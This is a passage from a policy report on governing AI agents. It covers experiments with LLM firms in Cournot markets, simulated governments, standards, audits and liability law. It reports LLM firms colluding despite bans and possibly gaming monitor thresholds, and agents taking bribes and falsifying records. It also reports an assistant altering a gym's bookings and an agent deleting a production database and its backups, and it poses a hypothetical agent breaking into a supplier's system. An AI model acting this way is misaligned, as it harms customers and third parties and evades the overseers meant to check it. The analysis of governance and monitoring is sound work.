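In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues applied the graph to the market division that Lin and colleagues had found. They used the same kind of market, a repeated Cournot market, in which firms choose quantities rather than prices in each round. Two firms sold the same two products, and a language model ran each firm. The models saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes on their plans, but they couldn't send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

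The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no governance. In the second, each prompt included a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, with a warning that someone might be monitoring the firm's decisions. The third used the governance graph. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which made six configurations. The researchers ran each configuration 15 times under each regime, or 90 runs per regime.

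The researchers measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's output is its best response to the other's, and gave each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| Average or share of 90 runs | No governance | Written ban | Governance graph |
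|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 5, and the mean tier fell in all six configurations. This is unlikely to be chance. Even with each configuration counted as a single observation, the p-value was 0.031, the lowest the test can produce with six configurations. The written ban made no reliable difference. It reduced Grok-4 Fast's mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

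The graph seems to have corrected the firms more than it deterred them. The Controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. If the threat of a penalty had been enough, the Controller would have issued far fewer. In one published notice, from round 25, a firm faced a fine of 100% of its profits and still had no clean rounds. Some of the fines may have been mistakes, since the researchers set the Oracle's thresholds to keep false alarms low but don't report how many occurred.

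It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. Every round, each firm received a notice with its current standing and advice to "diversify across commodities", whereas the written ban never changed. Firms might have followed the advice without any fines. A fourth regime with the same notices and no fines would have tested this, but the researchers report none.

For the same reason, the failure of the written ban is weak evidence against model alignment. The researchers tested a few lines in a prompt that also told the model to maximise profit, not a model whose developer had trained it not to collude.

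### What the Oracle could see

The Oracle used only public quantities, prices and market shares. It applied fixed thresholds without a language model, so a planted instruction could not have misled it. But it monitored concentration and specialisation, the same features the researchers used to score collusion. The Oracle and the score might therefore both have missed a firm that colluded in another way.

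Firms can collude without raising the collusion score. In the earlier example of two firms with no production costs, suppose each firm supplies 25 units of each product instead of the competitive 33. The price is then 50 and each firm earns 2,500, as much as if they had divided the market. But the collusion score would be zero, because each firm still makes both products equally and neither dominates. The Oracle also looked for firms that changed their output together or kept it nearly identical, which might have caught this. However, honest competitors with equal costs would look much the same. The written ban covered restricting output, but the notices did not list it among the monitored categories.

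The 16% fall in total profit suggests that firms did not simply switch to this form of collusion. But fines account for part of the fall, and the researchers give no figure for how much customers gained.

There is also slight evidence that the firms did only as much as the rules required. The Oracle measured concentration on a scale where 0.5 means that two firms share a product equally and 1 means that one has a monopoly. The manifest allowed relief from penalties at 0.65 or below. If the firms' costs mirrored each other, as in Lin and colleagues' market, competition would produce about 0.54, and the average under the governance graph works out at about 0.63. That is just inside the limit, but it would count as moderate collusion on the researchers' own scale. An average over 90 varied runs can't show that any firm aimed for the threshold. Pierucci and colleagues accept that agents may learn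 to game fixed thresholds, but they did not test for this.

The conditions were favourable in other ways too. The researchers had tuned the penalties in the same kind of market before the final runs. The market had only two firms, and neither could leave and return under a new name.

### Penalising agents or operators

Pierucci and colleagues observe that people often follow rules out of conscience or concern for their reputation, and that AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. They conclude that institutions for agents must rely entirely on formal penalties. But Reid and colleagues doubt that dismissal or a lawsuit can deter a short-lived program. If they are right, formal penalties may fail too.

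The Cournot experiment met three conditions that penalties need in order to work: each firm lasted for the whole run, its goal was profit, and every notice was added to the model's next prompt. A booking agent that shuts down after one task has no later round in which to lose money. A copy started the next day will have no record of the fine unless the harness includes it in the prompt, and the fine does not change the model.

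An agent suspended from trading in a market can do no further harm there, whatever it is trying to achieve. Restricting an agent is therefore more dependable than trying to influence its choices, provided it can't return under a new identity.

Fines make more sense for operators than for agents. The person or company that runs an agent usually lasts longer than the agent, has money to lose, and can change the prompt, the harness or the model. Törnberg also thinks accountability has to rest on identifiable operators, because agents are easy to copy and replace. Suppose an operator runs 100 agents and each breaks a rule for a gain of 10. An institution that detects 20% of violations catches about 20 of them. If it fines the operator 60 for each, the operator owes about 1,200 for a gain of 1,000, and still owes it after replacing the agents.

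Suspending an operator's entire fleet whenever one agent breaks a rule would be a mistake, though. If the Oracle wrongly flags one honest agent in 1,000 each day, an honest operator with 1,000 agents has a 63% chance of at least one false flag per day, so large operators would be suspended most of the time. A better system would pause the individual agent immediately and base the operator's penalty on how often its agents break the rules.

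Pierucci and colleagues also suggest training the model on records of agents that behaved well under a governance graph. This might give later copies habits that a fine can't. It might also teach them to satisfy the Oracle without necessarily competing honestly.

### Sandbox economies

Exclusion from a market is a serious penalty only if the market has a boundary. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be created deliberately or emerge as people adopt agents. It may be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other.

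In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's agents want to book the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One agent gives way and receives payment from the other in a currency made for agents, which it can later spend on a request that matters more to its user. If nobody could exchange anything in the sandbox for goods outside it, the payment would be worthless, so Tomašev and colleagues consider a completely sealed economy useless. If anyone could exchange the currency freely for dollars, a crash among the agents could spread to the wider economy. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A separate currency with human oversight of the exchange points would be a compromise.

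Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes. In practice, this means that agents will take part in the existing economy. No single company can prevent this, because permeability depends on what all companies do.

A deliberate sandbox would make sanctions easier to enforce. Its operators could require credentials, revoke them after a violation, and exclude the agent. Governments could go further and ban transactions with unregistered agents. However, an excluded agent loses only the difference in value between this market and the next best one. If that difference is 30 and 20% of violations are detected, the expected loss from a violation is 6, which won't deter an agent that gains 10 from it. A sandbox with strict rules therefore has to offer its members something valuable, such as trustworthy partners, or they will break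 the rules and risk exclusion.

### Whether rules matter more than the model

The case for governing agents through rules is stronger if rules change their behaviour more than switching to a better model would. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) compared the effects of rules and models in simulated governments, where LLM agents played bodies such as a treasury, a parliament and a central bank. Each government followed one of three templates, labelled communist, socialist and federal, though none represents a real country. The communist template concentrates executive power, the socialist one has an elected legislature and gives labour organisations a formal role, and the federal one divides power among separate branches.

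Another language model then read the transcripts and looked for abuses of power, such as bribery or falsified records.

| Runs with at least one failure | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 88% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

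Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed almost everywhere. They explain the exception by arguing that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm weak constraints.

The data do not support this explanation well. The model that failed in every run, even on the strictest measure, was the small Qwen3.5-4B. The larger Qwen3.5-9B did somewhat better on the stricter measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, surely more capable than either, had the lowest failure rate under two of the three templates. A simpler explanation is that some models behave so badly that none of these structures helped. If so, the exception is a good argument for choosing the model carefully.

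The main conclusion also depends on excluding those models. Claude's failure rate varied by 70 percentage points between templates, more than any other model's. Under the socialist template, failure rates varied by 90 points between models.

None of these percentages is precise, because each comes from only 8 to 12 runs. For GPT-5 mini under the socialist template, the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65%. The scoring is also sensitive to false flags, because a single flagged passage makes the whole run a failure. The study covers 28,112 passages, or about 156 per run if they came evenly from the 180 runs in the main results. At that length, a judge that wrongly flagged just 1% of passages would mark nearly 80% of honest runs as failures. The researchers counted only flags with high scores for confidence and severity, which should reduce such errors, but a template that produced longer transcripts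 could still look more corrupt because the judge would have more passages to flag wrongly.

The study also can't show which rules helped, because its templates differ in the number of agents, their roles and the economy around them, and do not compare different penalties. The researchers write that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but they report no figures for this and say they did not run the relevant comparisons.

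### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg draws seven principles from research on human institutions, including Ostrom's studies of how communities manage shared resources. He uses them to decide which rules are worth testing in his proposed experiments with matched populations, and illustrates the principles with a scientific journal in which AI agents write, review and edit the papers.

| Principle | In a journal run by agents |
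|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Agents remain editors only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Separate functions | One process judges whether a paper is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and record their views before reading anyone else's |
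| Criticism and correction | Agents earn rewards for replicating or challenging published work |
| Human direction | People set the research priorities, and agents choose the methods |
| Learning and adaptation | People compare different rules and revise them |

Several of Törnberg's proposals fill gaps in the governance graph. In the Cournot market, a firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour, but it had no way to contest a mistaken fine. Törnberg would let an independent party reassess such decisions. He also expects agents to exploit his proposals. If reviews earn credits, for example, operators may produce large numbers of superficial ones or agree to praise each other's papers. He suggests reviewing the reviews, which helps only if the second reviewers are more careful than the first.

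Törnberg designed and runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal that implements five of the principles. Its rules are in a public, machine-readable constitution, and it logs every decision. He does not report results from it, so the principles remain hypotheses.

His experiments would separately measure what a group achieves and whether it stays within its authorised purpose, because a rule could improve one and damage the other. The same method could resolve the doubts about the Cournot experiment. Researchers could give identical pairs of models the notices without the fines, the fines without the advice, or an Oracle whose thresholds the models do not know. They would also need to test combinations, since a penalty that works alone may encourage concealment when monitoring is weak.

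### Who writes the rules and who checks the enforcer

A Controller that can only follow the manifest has little discretion, so whoever writes the manifest holds the real power. The writer decides what counts as a violation and how much evidence the Oracle needs, and may not want strict rules. In the example of the two firms with no costs, an online marketplace that charges a percentage commission would earn 12.5% more if the firms colluded, so it would have a reason to set the Oracle's thresholds too high.

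In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) worry more generally about using software to control software. Agents act too fast for people to supervise, so the usual proposal is to add an automated supervisor, but each addition leaves less room for human decisions. They want people to lead the audits, and to define and record every agent's objectives so that responsibility for its actions can be traced to someone.

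Tomašev and colleagues think that automated oversight agents will be critical, given the number of transactions, but agree that these agents can't be effective on their own. The two positions are compatible if speed matters only for some decisions. Software could issue warnings and short suspensions immediately, since these are easy to reverse. People could hear appeals and decide on permanent exclusions. They could also check a random sample of the Oracle's decisions, including cases where it found nothing wrong, since otherwise they would find only its false alarms and not the violations it missed.

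Even when humans control the rules, they must still decide whose purposes the rules should serve. In the Cournot experiment, the researchers decided to protect competition, but the firms' owners would presumably have preferred higher profits. Törnberg points out that experiments can show whether agents keep to an objective but not whether the objective is legitimate. He thinks the people who set objectives must answer to those affected. In a marketplace, those affected would include the buyers, who pay the higher prices but have no agent in the suppliers' negotiations. One way to represent them would be to require the marketplace to get a competition authority's approval before changing the Oracle's thresholds.

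Almeida and colleagues would spread this authority among many independent bodies that adapt the rules to local problems. They cite GovAI, an Australian government platform on which public servants can try AI tools in controlled settings. With many bodies, a bad rule affects fewer people, and other bodies can learn from it. But an operator can move its agents to whichever market has the weakest rules, so each body may hesitate to set the strictest ones.

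## Standards and audits

If operators can move their agents to whichever market has the weakest rules, markets could respond by adopting the same standard. A standard is a published set of requirements, and an audit checks whether someone meets them. Several bodies had published standards or guidance for agents by late 2026, but following one of these documents may prove something very different from following another.

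### What conformity proves

Interoperability standards specify how agents connect, but an agent that conforms to them can still connect to a malicious server. MCP connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents communicate with one another. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the government's technology agency first gave its staff coding agents with no access to MCP servers. IMDA also suggests using the MCP connection as a checkpoint where a company can filter sensitive data and log requests, though the company has to add these controls itself.

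Security standards list protections that a system can be checked for. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from a non-profit that studies software security, lists risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. It helps developers decide what to defend against, but it is not a certification scheme. The Center for Internet Security's *CIS, Astrix, and Cequence release new AI security companion guides* announces guides that adapt an existing list of security controls to models, agents and MCP. Two security vendors that sell products in this area co-wrote the guides. According to New Business, the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements that cover agents.

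Management standards show that an organisation follows a process. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assess risks, assign responsibilities and correct problems it finds. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The standard sets no maximum failure rate for any particular agent.

Measurement standards, which would show that somebody tested an agent's behaviour in a stated way, are the least developed kind of standard. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document warns that test results can change with small differences in wording and that tests only partly reflect real conditions.

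One of IMDA's case studies suggests what such a standard would have to specify. The consultancy Knovel tested whether an internal agent at City Developments, a property company, leaked data between departments. Its testers used seven user accounts and four areas of data. They logged in as restricted users, asked increasingly indirect questions, for example about a hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Another tester could repeat this procedure, but a standard would also need to set the number of attempts and state whether a partial leak counts.

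| Kind of standard | What a pass would show about a shop's refund agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability | It can connect to the payment company's tools | It pays the wrong customer |
| Security | It has limited permissions and can't alter its logs | It misreads the refund policy |
| Management | Somebody assessed the risks and is responsible for them | The assessment was wrong |
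| Measurement | It made few enough errors in a stated test | Customers make requests that the test left out |

### What two frameworks ask of a deployer

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May. A shop that followed the framework would first decide whether refunds are a suitable job for an agent. The shop would judge how severe the damage could be from how much error the job tolerates, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, and whether its actions can be undone. It would judge how likely damage is from the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, the agent's exposure to untrusted material, and how much an outside vendor controls.

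Dayos, a software company, scored each type of request to its own IT help desk by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An LLM agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

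Next, the shop would limit the agent's tools and permissions, name the people responsible at the shop and its vendors, and decide which actions need human approval. IMDA also recommends monitoring the approvers, including how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. For example, someone who approves every refund within two seconds is probably not reading the requests.

Before launch, the shop would test whether the agent completes the task, follows policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and handles errors. It would repeat these tests over whole workflows and test the agent alongside any other agents it works with. It would then introduce the agent gradually, keep testing and monitoring it, and tell users what the agent can do and what remains their responsibility.

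The six cyber agencies are more cautious. An organisation that followed their advice on deploying and operating agents would have to:

- use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and increase their access and autonomy in phases
- give each agent the minimum privileges for its task, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions
- decide for itself which actions need human approval, without leaving this to the agent, and require approval before high-impact ones
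- make agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain
- monitor agents continuously and give them no write access to logs
- define who is legally accountable, test its plans for responding to a compromised agent, and arrange regular outside reviews of systems with powerful permissions

A company could follow one document and depart from the other. IMDA's examples include a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware and are never exposed to the agent, and the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total payment before each monthly run. Even with these strong controls, paying a company's staff is not a low-risk task.

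The agencies also recommend having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, which helps less if the agents are copies of one model.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

On 17 February 2026, NIST launched a programme to encourage common standards for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes its three strands. NIST supports industry-led standards and American leadership in the international bodies that write standards, encourages open-source protocols that let agents work together, and researches agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), this research includes security evaluations that consumers could use to compare agents.

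The clearest result by December 2026 was a set of ten identity tenets from a project linked to the initiative. According to Biometric Update, the project had yet to deliver its demonstrations and practice guide. In January, NIST had also asked for advice on securing agents, to inform voluntary guidelines. The launch announcement included a promise of guidelines "in the months ahead" but no dates, so there were no deadlines for judging whether they were late.

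NIST has done other relevant work that it does not seem to count as part of the initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented October's incident practices as progress on the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The article also mentions a testbed, launched in July, that evaluates models on data withheld from developers so that they can't train on it in advance. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. Shared terms should help people who write security standards, but deployers can't learn from them how often an agent fails.

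### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

NIST's guidelines for AI agents are voluntary, so Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* is premature in arguing that the initiative's launch turned the risks of agents into a matter of regulatory compliance. Its prediction that the guidelines will become de facto standards is more plausible, because a company can lose business or money by ignoring even voluntary guidelines.

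Large buyers have the most direct influence. A cloud company that chooses to sell to US federal agencies generally has to meet FedRAMP's requirements, including those on logging. Private buyers can set similar requirements by contract. If the shop's contract requires the company hosting its refund agent to keep logs for a year, deleting them after 90 days is a breach.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and combines it with audits and insurance. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has a good reason to make the standard strict, but less reason to care about harm that the policy excludes, such as higher prices for customers when agents stop competing.

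Courts may also use a voluntary standard to help decide whether a company took reasonable care. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company that skipped every test the framework recommends might struggle to justify that in court.

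### What an auditor would need to see

An audit is an independent examination of evidence against stated criteria, with a conclusion that other people can rely on. An auditor of the refund agent first has to establish which system she is examining, including the model version, prompt, harness, tools and permissions. If the shop changes any of these a week later, her conclusion may no longer hold. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates typically last three years, with a check each year, while developers release new models every few months.

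She then needs to test the controls herself, for example by attempting a forbidden refund to see whether the payment service refuses it. She also needs original logs, including the payment company's, and the results of every test the shop ran, because the shop could otherwise show her only the best one.

Even if an auditor finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen refunds, the error rate could still be about 1%, so a shop that makes 10,000 refunds a week might be getting about 100 of them wrong.

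Auditing a developer requires deeper access, as METR has argued, because a model may conceal its misbehaviour. Timing also matters. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion arrived at OpenAI only after the intrusion was over.

Evaluators embedded in an AI company could observe a training run as it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having such evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The value of these promises depends on the terms, because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or whom the company can remove at will, is in a weak position to report bad news.

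Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. In October, federal agencies also recommended independent external auditors in their incident practices, according to National Law Review. These practices are voluntary too.

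Some states want to go further. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's plan for a registry of AI auditors began with a 2025 bill, AB 1405. As introduced, the bill would require auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report misconduct. A registry helps people identify auditors, but enrolment alone does not show that an auditor is competent.

Another Californian bill, SB 813, was more ambitious as introduced in 2025. It would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Such bodies could develop expertise faster than a government department. But if developers can choose their certifier, and certification protects them in court, the most lenient certifier may attract the most customers. The state would have to check the certifiers' work and withdraw approval from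 careless ones.

Most of these measures concern developers. The shop may never meet an auditor unless an insurer or a large customer insists on one.

### Certified companies and unsafe agents

A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its agent makes mistakes every day, as long as the company has a process for finding and correcting them. The standard concerns management, so this is not a defect in it, but it becomes a problem when customers take the certificate as proof that the agent is safe. A more useful certificate would name the agent, its version and permissions, the tests it passed and the date the result expires.

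Harm between organisations is harder to audit. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about a user's AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

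An audit of the gym alone might have prevented the harm. A tester could have found that the booking system let one customer change another's place in the queue, and the gym could have fixed the flaw without knowing anything about the assistant. Many failures between firms probably involve a weakness that one of the firms could have found by itself.

Audits of individual firms would miss other failures, such as suppliers' agents no longer undercutting each other. Auditing the marketplace operator, which already holds everyone's prices, would be more practical. The audit would check whether the operator looks for collusion and acts on what it finds. But an open environment may have no operator to audit. IMDA acknowledges that testing is harder when agents cross organisational boundaries, especially if a company can't inspect the other side's system.

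Auditing each shop separately also misses the risk that many shops fail together because their agents run on the same model. Auditors could at least record which model and hosting company each shop depends on. A regulator could then combine these records to see how many shops one faulty update would affect.

### Whether to wait

There is a good case for waiting, because early standards can lock in poor designs. The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no standard method of authorisation, and its developers added one the following March. A law that required the first version would have made this improvement harder to adopt. IMDA revised its framework within four months, after feedback from more than 60 companies, to cover systemic and multi-agent risks and newer protocols.

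Standards can also favour large companies. Suppose an audit costs $50,000. That is half a cent per refund for a company whose agent makes 10 million refunds a year, but $5 per refund for a company whose agent makes 10,000. Large companies can also afford to send staff to the committees that write the requirements, where they may push for requirements their products already meet.

Delay also carries risks. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a software company, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task in May 2026 and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that IT Brew cites, 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving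 agents. This suggests that many deployers already need help, though it doesn't measure how often agents fail, since a company with one incident counts the same as a company with hundreds.

David Soto, chief information security officer at the security company Trellix, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely starting". He would like the government to explain how existing rules apply to agents. The six cyber agencies similarly advise organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks. Using existing rules and frameworks is quicker than writing a new standard and less likely to commit everyone to an immature design.

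The PocketOS case also shows that publishing advice is not enough. The agencies' guidance, published on 1 May, recommends human approval before an agent deletes critical records. Companies had good reasons to wait before choosing a protocol or a way to measure reliability, but human approval depends on neither. A buyer or insurer could already require it and let each company choose how to provide it.

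## Law, liability and public bodies

Buyers and insurers can set conditions for the companies they deal with, but a stranger harmed by an agent has no contract with anyone involved and must rely on the law. The law has to establish who should pay for harm that no person chose to cause.

### The problem of delegation

A homeowner can't be sure that an estate agent will hold out for the best price, because the agent knows the market better and may prefer a quick sale. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, and the common law has rules for it. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses the economic theory and the common law rules to analyse AI agents.

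Suppose a company asks an LLM agent to buy 20 servers by Friday at a good price. The agent reads hundreds of listings that nobody at the company will see, so it has information the company lacks. It also has discretion, since the instruction doesn't specify whether a refurbished server will do. And the company needs it to be loyal, for example by not favouring a supplier that pays the agent's vendor a commission. If the agent hands part of the search to a sub-agent, the same problems arise between the two agents.

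Employers deal with these problems by paying bonuses, checking people's work and dismissing those who cheat. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on LLM agents. A bonus motivates a salesperson who wants money, but an agent has no need for income and no career to protect. Agents' speed and scale also make them harder to supervise, and their actions may be hard to understand.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues more optimistically that designers can still limit which outcomes agents can reach, or reward agents for putting effort into work the principal wants done. Limits work, for example when a payment service blocks a payment to an unapproved merchant. Rewards seem less dependable because, like fines, they may have little effect on an agent that shuts down after one task.

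The law can avoid part of this difficulty by applying its incentives to people and companies instead. In American law, a program is not an agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it. A company therefore can't escape responsibility by claiming that its AI agent acted on its own.

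### Who pays when a purchasing agent harms a stranger

Suppose the supplier has only 20 servers left and is holding them for a clinic. The purchasing agent finds one of the supplier's passwords on a public website, logs in and transfers the clinic's reservation to its own company. The clinic has to postpone a move to a new records system and loses $100,000. Nobody told the agent to break in. The law could make any of three parties pay.

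| Who pays the clinic | What this encourages | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The developer that trained the model | Better training and safeguards for every customer | The company has less reason to restrict its agent |
| The company that deployed the agent | Narrow permissions, human approval and good logs | The company can't repair the model |
| The employee who gave the instruction | Careful instructions | She couldn't foresee the break-in, can't afford the loss and may hide it |

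Employers are usually liable for what employees do in the course of their work, so an employee would rarely pay. A consumer who runs a personal agent is in much the same position, except that there is no employer to pay instead.

The standard of liability matters as much as who is liable. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss to someone outside the company. Restricting its permissions would cost $2,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. Because the restrictions reduce the expected annual loss by $4,000, from $5,000 to $1,000, and cost only half that, the company will adopt them under either rule.

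Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the $1,000 of harm that remains after the company pays $2,000 for the restrictions. Under negligence, the victims bear it. If the agent is worth $2,500 a year to the company, the company will use it, even though the total cost to everyone is $3,000. Under strict liability, the company would bear the full $3,000 and would not use the agent.

Both calculations assume that victims can find out who harmed them and prove it. If only one in five can, a careless company expects to pay $1,000 a year in damages. That is less than the restrictions cost, so neither rule gives the company enough reason to adopt them. Liability therefore depends on the logs and identities that let investigators trace an action to a company.

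### "Solely responsible"

Contracts can change who bears the loss. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake.

The clinic never agreed to those terms, so they don't prevent it from suing the provider. They mainly affect claims between the provider and the company. If the company pays the clinic, it may be unable to recover anything from the provider, even if a flaw in the model caused the break-in.

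Suppose 10,000 companies use agents built on one model, and its provider could halve the remaining 1% risk by spending $1 million on a repair. The repair would prevent $5 million in expected losses a year (10,000 × 0.5% × $100,000). A provider that had to pay for those losses would make the repair. Under the "solely responsible" terms, it would do so only if customers would pay more for a safer model. Strictly liable customers should each be willing to pay up to $500 more a year, but they can't easily tell whether one model is safer than another, so hidden information again weakens the provider's incentive to make the repair.

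Providers have an argument for terms that hold customers responsible. A provider can't see which passwords, accounts and tasks a customer gives an agent, and customers may be careless with these if they can blame someone else. This justifies making customers responsible for how they deploy agents, but not for flaws that only the provider can repair. Large customers may be able to negotiate such a division, but a small shop probably has to accept the standard terms.

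### What existing law already covers

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but Dickinson Wright lists many existing laws that apply to them. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a wrong answer from its chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A federal court in Florida has allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of an AI hiring tool was itself liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

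Hacking laws fit less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims who lose at least $5,000 sue, but it covers intentional access without authorisation. The company in the example did not know about the break-in, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to have intended it. The clinic would probably have to argue negligence instead.

Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test these limits. The non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued the company and Sam Altman personally under consumer protection law, and wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved.

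Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, discussed the problem of intent at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He praised the common law for adapting old principles to new situations but also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main US bills on agents had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

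Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would give consumers the right to use large online platforms through an agent of their choice and require the platforms to provide an interface for such agents.

The June text of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers. Companies that offer agents and individuals who run their own would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could use these platforms' interfaces. The FTC could let them register by vouching for themselves, and it or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The FTC could also remove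 a provider from the register.

Registered agents would have duties like those of a trustee or a lawyer. An agent could not benefit at its user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's reasonable expectations. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and the second agent would owe the same duties. No contract, including a provider's terms of service, could waive these duties. For fines, each affected user would count as a separate violation.

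These duties protect the user but not outsiders. A consumer's agent that took over a clinic's servers to get its user a bargain might still be acting loyally. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority or follows a planted instruction. The bill also doesn't cover agents that operate the user's own browser, as many consumer agents do.

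The main objection to the draft is its timing. Tech Policy Press notes that the technical prerequisites, such as secure interfaces for agents, are not yet in place. The draft would have given NIST 180 days to identify or develop standards for verifiable delegation and other matters, which seems optimistic given the state of NIST's work on agent identity. If platforms had to open their interfaces before those standards were ready, attackers would have a new way in.

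Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the **Stop Rogue AI Act** in September. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), the bill would direct NIST to develop standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling the agents on an organisation's network. A hospital could use the standards to discover an agent that an employee had installed without permission, find out who built it and cut off its access.

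The bill would have NIST write standards, which are normally voluntary. Gottheimer's claim that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" therefore seems exaggerated, since a driver must have a licence before using the road. The main objection to the bill is that it may add little to what NIST is already doing. Its most useful contribution might be to make that work a legal duty, which NIST could not drop when priorities changed. The standards would also do more to help an organisation control the agents on its own network than to help outsiders whom those agents harm.

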